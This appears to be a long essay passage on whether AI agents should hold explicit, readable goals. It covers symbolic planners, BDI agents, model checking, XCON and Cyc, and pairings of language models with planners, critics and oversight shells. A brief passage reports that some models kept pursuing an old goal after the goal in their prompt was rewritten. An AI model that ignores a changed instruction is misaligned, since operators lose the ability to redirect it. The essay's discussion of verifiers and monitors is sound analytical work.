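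Finding the smallest set may take a lot of computation. With three differences there are eight sets to consider, but with 20 there are over a million, and testing each one means solving a planning problem. The robot also has to know what the person believes, which is harder than knowing its own beliefs. And if the robot is wrong about the storeroom, its explanation will give her the same false belief.

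Wang and colleagues' results fit this account, since people rated the facts behind the robot's choice highest and the goal almost lowest. But the participants rated prepared explanations, and no program compared their beliefs with the robot's.

Wang and colleagues propose a much simpler model of the user for deciding *when* to explain. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that the user expects next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. This is based on their finding that surprise predicts whether people want an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. The program is easy to add to a BDI agent, but it stores only pairs of actions. Once the robot has explained why it went into the hall after picking up a parcel, it won't explain this again, even if it has a different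 reason next time.

### Proving that an agent never does what it believes is unsafe

A model checker can cover all of an agent's behaviour if the program is small enough. The SPIN analysis of Remote Agent needed a simplified model of the program, but AJPF (Agent Java Pathfinder) works directly on the code of a BDI agent. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, describe how it does this:

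1. It runs the agent in a special version of Java's virtual machine, which can go back to any point where the program could have continued differently and try the alternative.
2. After each step of the agent's reasoning, it looks in the agent's data structures and records which of the relevant beliefs, goals and intentions are there.
3. It joins these records into a graph of states and checks whether any path through the graph violates the property that the designer wants to prove.

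The property language has symbols for an agent's beliefs (B), goals (G), intentions (I) and most recent action (A), and for what is perceptible in its environment (P). For the parcel robot, a designer could write

$$\Box\,\neg\big(\mathrm{I}_{robot}\,\mathrm{use(hall)} \wedge \mathrm{B}_{robot}\,\mathrm{unsafe(hall)}\big)$$

which means that the robot never intends to use the hall while believing that the hall is unsafe. If the robot can learn of a spill after it has adopted the intention and needs another step to drop it, the checker will find a violation. The designer then has to decide whether to change the program or allow the robot a moment to react.

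Explicit goals and beliefs make the second step possible. AJPF determines whether an agent believes something by checking whether the agent's belief set contains the corresponding formula, and a neural network has no such set.

Dennis and colleagues tested AJPF on an agent that assigns positions to four satellites and waits for their replies. Any reply could arrive or fail to arrive after each of the agent's actions, and AJPF explored all the combinations. It took 5 minutes 25 seconds to check that the agent never believes something bad has happened. More complicated properties took up to 9 minutes 22 seconds, but AJPF ran out of call stack memory on the most complicated one.

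Most of this time went into building the graph, which AJPF can instead build once and export to SPIN. SPIN took between 2 and 22 seconds to check each property and could handle the one that AJPF could not. Checking all six properties this way would take about 10 minutes, whereas AJPF alone had needed almost 37 minutes for the first five.

The graph can be far smaller than the number of paths suggests, because different paths often lead to the same state. One program that Dennis and colleagues exported, for an uncrewed aircraft, has only 14 states. But Winikoff and Cranefield judged in 2014 that model checkers could still deal only with quite small agent programs. They also noted that one of the main earlier projects had left out failure handling, which causes most of the growth in paths.

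The aircraft program also shows how much depends on accurate beliefs. The agent uses a radar that is 90% reliable to decide whether a collision is coming, and it makes an evasive manoeuvre whenever it believes that one is. A property that refers to the agent's *belief* in a collision would therefore hold on every run. Dennis and colleagues instead used Prism, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate how likely the aircraft is to evade when there really is a potential collision, and the result was 90%.

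In a larger version, the aircraft also had to take off, deal with air traffic control and follow instructions to land or change its heading. The probability that it made an evasive manoeuvre when a collision was possible fell to 30%. It did not necessarily crash in the other 70% of cases, since it might have been landing or turning for another reason. But proving only that the agent acts on its beliefs would not have shown a designer that the probability could be this low.

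The figures also assume that the radar was measured correctly. AJPF uses its own interpreters for agent languages, which may differ from the ones people normally use to run the agents. Dennis and colleagues compare this to choosing between two compilers for the same language, and suggest using AJPF's interpreter in finished systems that need safety certification.

### Predicting the result, and predicting the next action

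None of this shows that people who read an agent's goal can predict its actions. Wang, Broekens, Winikoff and their colleagues asked people how useful or convincing they found an explanation, and an explanation can convince people after an action even if it would not have helped them predict it.

A small experiment on teamwork comes closest to testing prediction. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, had 16 people each work with a BDI agent to collect coloured blocks from a set of rooms as quickly as possible. The two couldn't see each other, so a person who could predict the agent's movements would avoid searching the same room or fetching the same block. Each person played twice. The agent reported what it saw and did in both games, and in one it also gave the goal of each action, for example that it was going to a room *to look for an orange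 block*.

People thought they had a better idea of what the agent was doing when it gave its goals (6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.1), but their rating for understanding the reasons behind its behaviour hardly changed, from 5.7 to 5.9. The teams were no faster, taking 596 seconds on average with the goals and 593 without them.

Harbers and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple, since people could usually guess the agent's goal from its actions. Reading the longer messages may also have taken as much time as it saved. With 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, it gives a reason not to treat people's sense that they understand an agent as evidence that they can predict it.

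An agent's goal is more useful for predicting what it will achieve than how it will achieve it. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how often the 363-action program would fail if each action had an independent 5% chance of failing. Failure handling would reduce the program's failure rate from 72% to 0.8%, because the agent would have so many other plans to try. With failure handling, someone who knew only the top-level goal could predict the result with over 99% confidence, but would have to choose among about 10¹⁰⁷ successful paths to predict how the agent would get there.

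That confidence depends on the agent having another plan that still works. If, at each attempt, there is also a 5% chance that none of the remaining plans applies, the failure rate rises to 12.8%. It could rise further if failures have a common cause, such as building work that blocks every route to room 2. Even if the parcel will almost certainly reach room 2, the robot's operator may also need to know which route it will take, because whether the vase survives depends on the route.

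## Why did most of the field turn away from these designs?

The better explanations for the move away from explicit goals concern everything else a program needs. Writing the goal At(parcel, room2) takes a few seconds, but somebody also has to describe the rooms, doors and grippers, keep those descriptions up to date, and connect them to a camera. Unpredictable routes to a goal do not explain the move, because most of the field adopted neural networks, which are usually harder to predict than BDI agents.

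### Twelve rule changes a day

The best records of how much work such descriptions take come from *expert systems*, the commercial side of symbolic AI in the 1980s. These programs apply specialist knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who did much to promote them, coined the term *knowledge acquisition bottleneck* for their main difficulty. Programmers had to extract knowledge from experts and write it down piece by piece, and this held the programs back more than any weakness in their reasoning.

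Polit, who worked at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), thought that upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON, the most famous expert system, checked orders for DEC's VAX computers. It looked for missing essential parts and parts that didn't work together, completed the order, and worked out where each component went in the cabinets. John McDermott (not the Drew McDermott who wanted to rename GOAL) and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University delivered the first version in 1980, with about 750 rules. DEC's engineers needed about a year and much help from the university to take over its maintenance, according to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*. DEC later trained maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

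*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language.

Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* credits XCON with 80,000 orders by 1986, 95–98% accuracy and estimated savings of $25 million a year, enough to pay for many rule changes. The bottleneck is a stronger objection to programs that save less money or must do many jobs, since each new job needs its own rules.

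Part of XCON's trouble came from the form of its knowledge. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a similar program built at AT&T for telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as DEC's computers. Its developers mostly described the components and their permitted combinations instead of writing rules for what to do next. Software could check these descriptions for contradictions, product experts could read them with a little help, and PROSE could use them both to produce configurations and to check ones that customers had designed. Getting a specification to the factory had taken 7 to 14 days by hand, but PROSE could send a valid order at the push of a button. Symbolic AI therefore had a decent answer to XCON's maintenance problem, but people still had to enter every change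 to the product, on a schedule they didn't control.

### Forty years of writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat thought the real problem with expert systems was their lack of knowledge outside their specialities. A medical program might diagnose a rusty car with measles if a user entered that the patient had reddish spots. In 1984, Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that all such programs lacked. Once Cyc contained enough of this knowledge, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading.

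In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) describe how staff looked for places where a writer had relied on the reader's common sense, such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". The reader knows that "its" refers to the horse, because barns don't have heads. Somebody then generalised this as far as possible ("animals have heads"), wrote it in logic, and chose the contexts in which it applied. Good generalisations saved a lot of work. A single rule about the biological classification of species made around a hundred million statements like "no moose is a mouse" unnecessary.

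*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-written axioms for Cyc, or 10,000 per person-year. By 2023, Cyc had tens of millions of assertions after 2,000 person-years of work. Even if "tens of millions" means 30 million, the average had risen only to 15,000 per person-year. These counts ignore differences in quality, but they show no sign of the acceleration Lenat had hoped for.

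Reasoning with this knowledge was difficult too. Cyc's logic could express what one person wants another to believe, but a general theorem prover for such an expressive logic is extremely slow. Lenat's team added over 1,100 specialised reasoners for problems such as chains of "is located in". After noticing that more than a million queries in a row had reached the general prover and timed out, they switched it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

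Cyc did find customers, but the results were modest for the effort. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes a system that helped doctors find patients for studies, and another that flagged a possible case of insider dealing because two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc could show every step of such an argument, which language models still can't reliably do.

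In 1995, Lenat wrote that nobody knew how far users would get with something simpler than Cyc. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) consider this question still open, though they accept that other methods have made great progress on many of Cyc's intended uses, such as translation and understanding speech. Robot planning is a stronger example for their view, because engineers still write the necessary knowledge afresh for each project.

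### A letter on top of the parcel

Adding more knowledge would not have helped if a program needed an unlimited amount of it. A *brittle* program works in the situations its rules cover and fails just outside them. Two famous problems make brittleness hard to avoid.

STRIPS avoided the frame problem by assuming that an action changes only what is in its operator's lists. Without this assumption, a model with 20 actions and 50 properties would need almost 1,000 axioms to state what each action leaves unchanged. Logicians spent years on ways to express the same default in pure logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this technical version of the problem as more or less solved, so the problem can't explain why the field moved on.

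A harder version of the problem remains. Suppose a letter is lying on the parcel when the robot picks it up. The operator Take mentions only the parcel, so after the delivery the robot's memory still contains At(letter, room1). A programmer can add a rule that objects move with whatever they are resting on, but the letter might slide off in the hall, or the parcel might now be blocking a door. The robot can't recheck every fact in its memory after every action, and to recheck only the relevant ones, it needs a way to identify them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

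One reply is that people miss consequences too, so a robot only has to be about as good as they are. Fodor answered that somebody still has to decide where the robot should stop looking for consequences. An engineer can reasonably decide that by hand for a robot that handles one kind of parcel in one building, but not for a robot that has to work anywhere.

The *qualification problem* is that no list of preconditions can cover everything an action needs in order to succeed. McCarthy illustrates it in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of a 1980 paper on logic, with the puzzle of getting six people across a river in a small boat. A listener objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. Besides its written preconditions, the parcel robot's Take action requires that nobody has glued the parcel to the shelf, that the handle won't tear, and so on.

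McCarthy's remedy, *circumscription*, was to collect all these exceptions under one heading:

$$\mathrm{At(robot},x) \wedge \mathrm{At(parcel},x) \wedge \mathrm{Empty(gripper)} \wedge \neg\mathrm{Prevented(Take)} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Works(Take)}$$

The robot assumes that nothing prevents Take unless its facts imply that something does. If it knows that glue prevents lifting and then learns that the parcel is glued down, it withdraws the conclusion that Take will work. In ordinary logic, it couldn't do this, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

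This makes the operator usable, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge. A robot with no rule about glue will go to room 1, pull at the parcel, fail, and very likely plan to do the same again. Gryz blames such failures partly on researchers testing their programs in *microworlds*, tiny domains, such as a world of ten blocks, that left out complications like glue.

Learned systems are brittle as well. A network trained only on loose parcels may also keep pulling on a stuck one. But an engineer can repair the network by giving it examples of stuck parcels, without having to think of a predicate for glue or whatever else holds them down.

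### Were explicit models a mistake from the start?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, thought adding rules could never be enough. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor has specified, but an experienced driver does it by feel and may be unable to state any rule. Dreyfus concluded that an expert system captures the rules experts give when pressed, not how they work. He also saw a regress in the standard treatment of relevance. A program has to recognise its context to know which facts matter, but recognising the context already requires that knowledge.

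The evidence supports Dreyfus only in part. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with massive search and a scoring function that people had largely designed, so a machine didn't need a grandmaster's intuition to win at chess. His argument was much more accurate about seeing, walking and ordinary conversation, where hand-written rules fell far short and learning eventually succeeded. But the learning ran on ordinary digital computers, which counts against the view that Dreyfus had shown a limit on computers themselves and not just on rules.

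The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a more practical objection. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, he proposed building a robot from many simple activities, or layers, that run in parallel, each connected directly to sensors and motors. A parcel robot might have one layer that avoids obstacles, another that wanders, a third that grabs anything shaped like a parcel, and a fourth that heads for room 2 whenever the gripper is full. No layer maintains a map or a plan. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that the design of ordinary computers had led AI researchers towards a model of thought quite unlike biological intelligence.

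Most critics of symbolic AI attacked its models of the world, but Brooks also objected to stored goals. Jordanous (2020) quotes a later clarification of Brooks's position, which allows a robot partial models of the world but rejects "explicit representations of goals within the machine". The drawback, as with any robot that runs on fixed rules, is that a new destination means rewriting a layer.

Brooks's robots moved well in cluttered rooms, but they did little that required thinking ahead. Dreyfus, who was sympathetic, wrote that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks conceded that nothing built so far came close to what many people dreamed of. Etzioni, in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that research on complete agents didn't need robots, because an operating system or a database is also a real environment and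 experiments there cost much less. His argument answers the demand for robots, but it also avoids the problem of vision, where symbolic programs were weakest.

Agre and Chapman (1987) argued in *Pengi* that most everyday activity is improvised. Their program played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. It appeared to plan, but it had no explicit model of the game's world and decided what to do from moment to moment. Matthew Ginsberg, a planning researcher, objected in 1989 that a program with a ready response to every situation would have to be impossibly large.

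Chapman answered Ginsberg's objection with Blockhead, which stacked blocks correctly from any starting arrangement using a simple visual system and a circuit of only 152 logic gates. The circuit stayed small because the visual system picked out the few blocks that mattered at each moment. This is a good reply to the objection, at least for tasks with so much structure. But Blockhead's visual system read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulator's data, so it did not have to do the hard part of vision.

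Agre and Chapman still saw a role for plans. In *What are plans for?* (1988), they compared using a plan to following instructions in ordinary language, which a person interprets on the spot, rather than to running a program. Planning researchers accepted much of this. PRS and Remote Agent both combined stored goals with a component that reacted quickly to events, so by the 1990s the argument was mostly about how much to plan.

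### Did the money run out?

Funding for AI collapsed twice. In 1973, a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to cut most of its support for AI research. At about the same time, the American defence agency DARPA, which had paid for much of the early work, became stricter about funding. The second collapse followed the boom in expert systems. In 1987, the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers specialised for AI programs, collapsed as ordinary workstations became fast enough to replace them. Many of the companies that sold expert systems disappeared over the next few years.

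People involved in the boom had foreseen problems. Polit warned other companies against inflated expectations, and in *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) compared unrealistic hopes with the results of actual projects. In *Tiger in a Cage*, Feigenbaum (1993) still maintained that expert systems often performed at a world-class level, but only in narrow areas.

The crashes help explain when symbolic AI lost its dominance, but not why neural networks replaced it. Neural networks were also short of funding in the 1970s and were unfashionable again for much of the 1990s and 2000s. If money had been the only cause, symbolic AI could have recovered when funding did.

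### A million labels instead of a million axioms

Neural networks eventually recognised objects in photographs more accurately than hand-written rules had. In 2012, a network called AlexNet entered a competition to identify the main object in each photograph from 1,000 categories. With five guesses per image, it missed 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Training had adjusted the network to fit about 1.2 million labelled examples, so nobody had to write rules for telling a leopard from a jaguar.

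That is close to the number of axioms in Cyc in 1995, and people had supplied every label. But each of Cyc's axioms had taken a trained specialist 12 minutes on average, whereas anyone can judge in a few seconds whether a photograph contains a leopard. Learning therefore still relied on people for knowledge, but it let ordinary people supply that knowledge as examples. Language models require even less of this work, because they learn mainly from text that people had already written for other reasons.

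After advances in perception, neural networks also began to learn skills. In 2015, DeepMind described a network that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score, using the same design for each. A symbolic planner would have needed a separate model of each game and a program to find the objects on its screen.

In an influential 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers had spent 70 years repeatedly building their own understanding of problems into their programs. This helped at first, he wrote, but general methods that used more computation eventually did better. Brooks replied the same month that people still put a lot of ingenuity into learned systems, for instance by designing networks that treat an object the same way wherever it appears in an image. Brooks has a point about 2019, but developments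 since then have mostly supported Sutton.

Sutton names learning and search as two general methods that benefit from more computation, and classical planners work by searching. His argument is therefore not a case against everything in symbolic AI, though it is easy to misread as one, and he gives no reason to stop writing goals down.

### What did deep learning actually throw away?

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, by 155 wins to 6 in a match of 1,000 games. AlphaZero still had the rules of the game, which specify what each move does, and a written test for a win, a draw or a loss. A STRIPS programmer would recognise both, though people often describe AlphaZero as a triumph of learning over hand-written knowledge.

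It also searched. To choose a move in position $s$, it played out many possible continuations, at each step following the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the continuations that began with $a$, $P(s,a)$ is the network's initial estimate of how promising $a$ was, and $N$ counts how often the search had visited the position or tried the move. $c$ controls how readily the search explores. If a continuation reached the end of the game, AlphaZero scored it with the written test. Otherwise, it used the network's estimate of who was winning.

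AlphaZero had an explicit goal, but that goal had limited control over its play. Suppose somebody edits the test for winning so that the player who gets checkmated wins. In the middle of a game, few of the continuations AlphaZero searches reach checkmate, so it relies mostly on its network, which still estimates values for ordinary chess. It would probably play its usual strong moves and try not to give checkmate only once it reached a crushing position. It would have to train again to play the new game well, whereas a classical planner would use the new goal in its next plan.

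Its successor MuZero, from 2019, played the same games about as well, but it searched with a learned model of the game and relied on predicted values even for positions where the game was over. It used the result set by the game's rules only in training.

| System | What people wrote | Does the running program consult the written goal? | Model of what actions do |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | Goal formula | Yes, throughout | People wrote it |
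| AlphaZero | Test for win, draw or loss | Yes, where the search reaches the end of a game | People wrote it |
| MuZero | The same test | No, only the training process does | The program learned it |
| Atari network | The game's score | No, only the training process does | None |

Every system in the table began with a goal or score that a person had written down. The hand-written domain model mostly disappeared. In many systems, the goal then moved from the running program into the training process, so people could no longer redirect the finished agent by changing the goal. This move was a side effect of how people trained the networks and did not happen because they had discovered that stored goals work badly. Of the main complaints against symbolic AI, only Brooks's was about the goal.

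Hand-written models also survived where they took little enough work to write. Companies still sell programs that configure complex products much as PROSE did, and planners still schedule spacecraft. In *F.E.A.R.*, a shooting game from 2005, enemy soldiers chose their actions with a planner based on STRIPS. Its designers could list everything a soldier might do, and the game supplied the position of every door and table, so the soldiers never had to recognise one. Warehouse operators get part of this advantage by sticking barcodes to the floor for their robots to read.

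## What happens when learned components are joined to explicit goals?

Language models have made written goals much easier to produce. An operator no longer has to know PDDL to give the parcel robot a goal formula, because a model can translate her English. She can also have the model write the plan, suggest goals of its own, or run the whole errand from a list that it keeps as text. How much she can still learn from reading the goal depends on which of these she chooses.

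Suppose she tells the robot to take the parcel to room 2 and not to break the vase. The parcel is in room 1, the vase stands in the doorway between the two rooms, and the hall is clear.

| Design | What the language model does | What ordinary code does | Where the goal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Turns the request into a PDDL problem | Finds a plan and checks it | A goal formula |
| Proposer | Writes a plan | Checks the plan and sends back errors | The checkers |
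| BDI shell | Suggests goals and plans | Adopts, monitors and drops them | A record of intentions |
| Text agent | Decides every step | Carries out single commands | The prompt and a to-do list |

### Translating the request

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, described the best-known translator. A person writes the domain file in advance. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, receives the request together with one example of a description and its PDDL version, and writes the problem file. A classical planner called Fast Downward solves the problem, and GPT-4 puts the plan back into English. For the parcel, the goal should come out as

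`(:goal (and (at parcel room2) (intact vase)))`

If the domain file records that squeezing through the doorway breaks the vase, the planner will send the robot through the hall.

On 20 block-stacking problems, this method found the shortest plan 90% of the time. GPT-4 planning alone did so 15% of the time, or 30% counting plans that worked but were longer than necessary. Liu and colleagues also had a real robot put a mustard bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can. The planner's route took 22 units of travel because it dealt with the can on the way, whereas GPT-4's own plan went to the pantry first and took 31.

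The translator still failed on every problem about painting floor tiles, typically because GPT-4 had left out some of the facts about which tiles were connected. Those failures were obvious because the translated problems had no solution and the planner returned nothing. A worse mistake would be to drop `(intact vase)` from the parcel goal. The file would still be valid PDDL, the planner would find a short plan through the doorway, the plan checker VAL would accept it, and the robot would break the vase.

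Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, measured how often language models write PDDL files that work but state the wrong problem. Because many different files can state the same problem, their program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds any facts that must be true whenever the goal is, and tests whether the graphs match, ignoring differences in object names. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were readable PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% stated the right problem.

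That last figure understates how well GPT-4o understood requests, because a large share of the models' errors came from following a more common version of the domain file instead of the one supplied, for example by adding object types that the supplied file didn't use. But a user who trusted any file the planner could solve would have accepted 94.4% of GPT-4o's files.

Newer models have nearly closed this gap on the same benchmark. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave each model one worked example and up to three attempts, with feedback after each failure. The GPT-4o row comes from Zuo and colleagues' larger test, which provided no examples or feedback.

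| Model | File had a valid plan | File stated the right problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

Each of the newer scores is based on about 60 problems, so even with a perfect score, the true error rate could be as high as 5% (at 95% confidence).

Problems that involve time and quantities are still hard to judge. The two strongest models each wrote files that passed at least 93% of the automatic checks, but only 7% to 25% of their files matched the reference version. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since there may be several reasonable ways to write the problem. But some mismatches were mistakes, such as leaving out the instruction about what to minimise. A plan for such a file can reach the goal while wasting fuel.

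The English in these benchmarks is also suspiciously close to PDDL ("b1 is on the table"). *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 requests collected from employees of a company that tests video games. More than half of the requests came from people who had never written PDDL or seen the domain files. The models handled 92% to 96% of the requests correctly.

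Half of the 90 requests could not be expressed in the domain file, so the correct response was to refuse them. The models wrote a goal anyway for two to four of these 45. An earlier prompt without examples of why a request might be impossible to express produced many more such errors. For the parcel robot, this is probably the most dangerous kind of mistake. If the domain has no predicate for the vase, a translator that writes `(at parcel room2)` without warning leaves the operator believing that the robot will protect the vase.

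Once the formula exists, the operator can read and edit it as a STRIPS user could. A learned model translates her words into the formula, and she can check the translation by comparing one sentence with one line of PDDL. But the model also writes the starting facts, and there can be many more of those to check. Some of Rosa and colleagues' problems had 57.

Rosa and colleagues included a critic in their system, another language model that makes the comparison in her place, and checked 24 of its verdicts by hand. It was right about 13, hardly better than chance. Three of the 12 files it accepted misrepresented the request, and eight of the 12 it rejected were fine. A wrong rejection can make a good file worse, because the system then asks for a revision. In one set of problems, GPT-4.1-mini's revisions lowered the share of files that matched the reference from 67% to 57%. GPT-4.1-mini was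 also the critic in the main experiments, and a stronger model may give more accurate verdicts.

### When the model also writes the rules

LLM+P needs a person to write the domain file, which is most of the work in classical planning. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write that file too. Its agent drafts the domain and problem files, runs VAL and Fast Downward on them, and uses the error messages to edit them, for up to 50 rounds. A second model reviews the resulting plan without seeing the PDDL and points out steps that make no sense. For instance, in a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, models often write rules that let a robot arm pull a ring out from under another.

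Laule and colleagues ran each plan in a separate simulator whose rules the agent had never seen, because success under the agent's own rules is weak evidence that a plan works. The agent's plans worked on 95 of 106 problems. Language models that planned directly solved at most 79, and the team's adaptations of earlier translators solved at most 48.

In this design, the goal formula is a less reliable guide to what a plan will protect. The model might write the operator for squeezing through the doorway but omit its effect of breaking the vase. The goal would still contain `(intact vase)`, but VAL would accept a plan through the doorway because it relies on the same faulty operators. Anyone who wants to know what the goal protects must therefore read the operators as well. This is possible because they are text, but it is much of the domain engineer's job.

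### Rejecting bad plans

A language model can also write the plan itself, and other programs can check it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues for this arrangement on the grounds that models are good at producing ideas but bad at verifying them. The model proposes a plan, a set of critics checks it, and the problems they find go into the next prompt. The user gets a plan only when all the mandatory critics accept it. ChatHTN's verifier tasks apply the same idea to missing HTN methods.

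In the parcel errand, the model might first propose taking the parcel and squeezing through the doorway. VAL simulates this plan and reports that `(intact vase)` is false at the end. Given this error, the model proposes going through the hall instead, and the new plan passes. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) describes early tests in which feedback from VAL raised success to 82% on block-stacking within 15 rounds, and to 70% on parcel logistics.

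Critics can test requirements that are awkward to write as a goal formula. In travel planning, one critic can check the budget and another whether the trip has enough variety. *A Survey on Large Language Models* reports that language models were reliable critics for the strict requirements and several of the common-sense ones, and could list most of the critics the task needed. This is hard to reconcile with the 13 correct verdicts out of 24, though checking a budget is a much narrower task than comparing a whole PDDL file with a description. Any guarantee covers only the requirements that the critics were set up to check, and only where those critics are reliable.

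A person who reads the critics learns what every accepted plan will satisfy. The model determines which of the acceptable plans the robot gets, and how it does so is hard to inspect. Editing the goal also works less well than it does with a planner. If the operator changes the destination to room 3 in the checker but not in the prompt, the model will keep proposing trips to room 2 and the checker will reject them all. The system will fail safely, leaving the parcel where it is.

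NASA used a version of this design on Mars. Human drivers normally plan the Perseverance rover's route by choosing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. For two drives in December 2025, Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints. According to JPL, the models used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples and to generate a continuous path. Before sending the drive commands, engineers tested them on a virtual replica of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

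The simulation's stated purpose was to check that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. A route could pass that test and still be longer than necessary or bypass a rock that the geologists wanted to see. Anyone can easily inspect the waypoints by plotting them on a map, but the map doesn't show why the model chose to go left of a ripple. The waypoints also don't determine the exact path, because the rover compares several options as it drives. Two successful drives show that the arrangement can work, but they provide very little evidence about how often it would fail.

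### Who decides when to stop?

A checker examines a plan before the robot sets off. During the delivery, something also has to determine whether the robot should carry on. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, assigns this to a shell of ordinary components borrowed from BDI agents. The language model can suggest beliefs, goals and plans, but explicit rules control what happens to them:

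- *Adoption filters* determine when a suggested goal becomes an intention, for example after a feasibility check or a person's approval.
- *Execution monitors* track whether the conditions for the intention still hold.
- *Reconsideration policies* specify how often, and in response to what, the agent plans again.

Suppose the model responds to the operator's request with two goals, to deliver the parcel and to move the vase out of the doorway first. The filter adopts the delivery goal but holds back the other until a person approves it, because the robot has no permission to handle the vase. The shell stores the delivery goal with its plan and releases one step at a time. If the operator cancels, a monitor drops the intention to deliver, regardless of what the model would have done next.

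Nowaczyk's example is an agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of vehicles. When a battery overheats, the model suggests that recent fast charging in hot weather may have unbalanced its cells. It proposes fetching detailed temperature data, running a simulation and, if the risk is high, limiting the vehicle's power. The shell checks the format and permissions of every command, and allows the power limit only because someone can reverse it. If any check fails, the agent does nothing and calls a person.

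The fleet is imaginary, so the example shows how the parts fit together but not how well they perform. In Arjmandi's puzzle-game test, the agent abandoned its plan when it had no external store, which suggests the same conclusion, but the test was very small.

An operator can read the record of intentions to see what the robot is committed to. If every command has to pass through the shell, the record also controls behaviour, so deleting the delivery stops the robot. Unlike in PRS, she can't look up everything the agent might do in a plan library, because the model may write a new plan each time. Ordinary code can test whether At(parcel, room2) is true, but it can't test "deliver the parcel carefully". Nowaczyk therefore asks for unambiguous, measurable goals, so somebody still has to translate the request into that form.

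Many developers do without the shell. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) surveyed attempts to combine the two approaches in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*. They noticed that several language-model agents keep a written account of their surroundings that works much like a set of beliefs, though nobody calls it that. Like Ricci and colleagues, they worry about *eliminativism*, the view that beliefs, desires and intentions are unnecessary once a learned model performs well without them.

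Agiollo and Omicini accept that these agents perform remarkably well, and that leaving out the old structure may do no harm in simple systems. They worry that larger systems will become difficult to engineer. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction about maintenance, and XCON's twelve rule changes a day show that explicit structure can also take a lot of work to maintain.

### Does a to-do list control anything?

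In the simplest design, the goal is a paragraph in the prompt. For longer jobs, the agent may also write itself a to-do list, as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does. For the parcel errand, the list might be:

1. Go to room 1 through the hall.
2. Pick up the parcel.
3. Go to room 2 through the hall. Avoid the doorway because of the vase.
4. Put the parcel down.

The program includes this text whenever it calls the model, and the model writes the next command. The text is easy to read and edit, but no code enforces item 3. If the model produces a command that sends the robot through the doorway, the program will carry it out. A tick beside an item is weak evidence that the item is finished, because the model that did the work usually adds the tick. In Nowaczyk's shell, by contrast, code could mark the delivery as done only after a separate test had found the parcel in room 2.

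There is little direct evidence about to-do lists, and the closest available evidence is about goals in prompts. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal halfway through a run, some models switched to the new goal immediately and others kept pursuing the old one. The same written goal can therefore determine what one agent does but not what another does, and a person can't tell which agent will follow it by reading the text.

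An agent also has to recognise when it has achieved the goal described in the text. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 explore different sequences of actions and judge how promising each one was. It ranked them sensibly but often misjudged whether a plan had reached the goal. Current models are far more capable, but an agent with a text goal still relies on the model for this judgement, whereas a planner tests the goal with a few lines of code.

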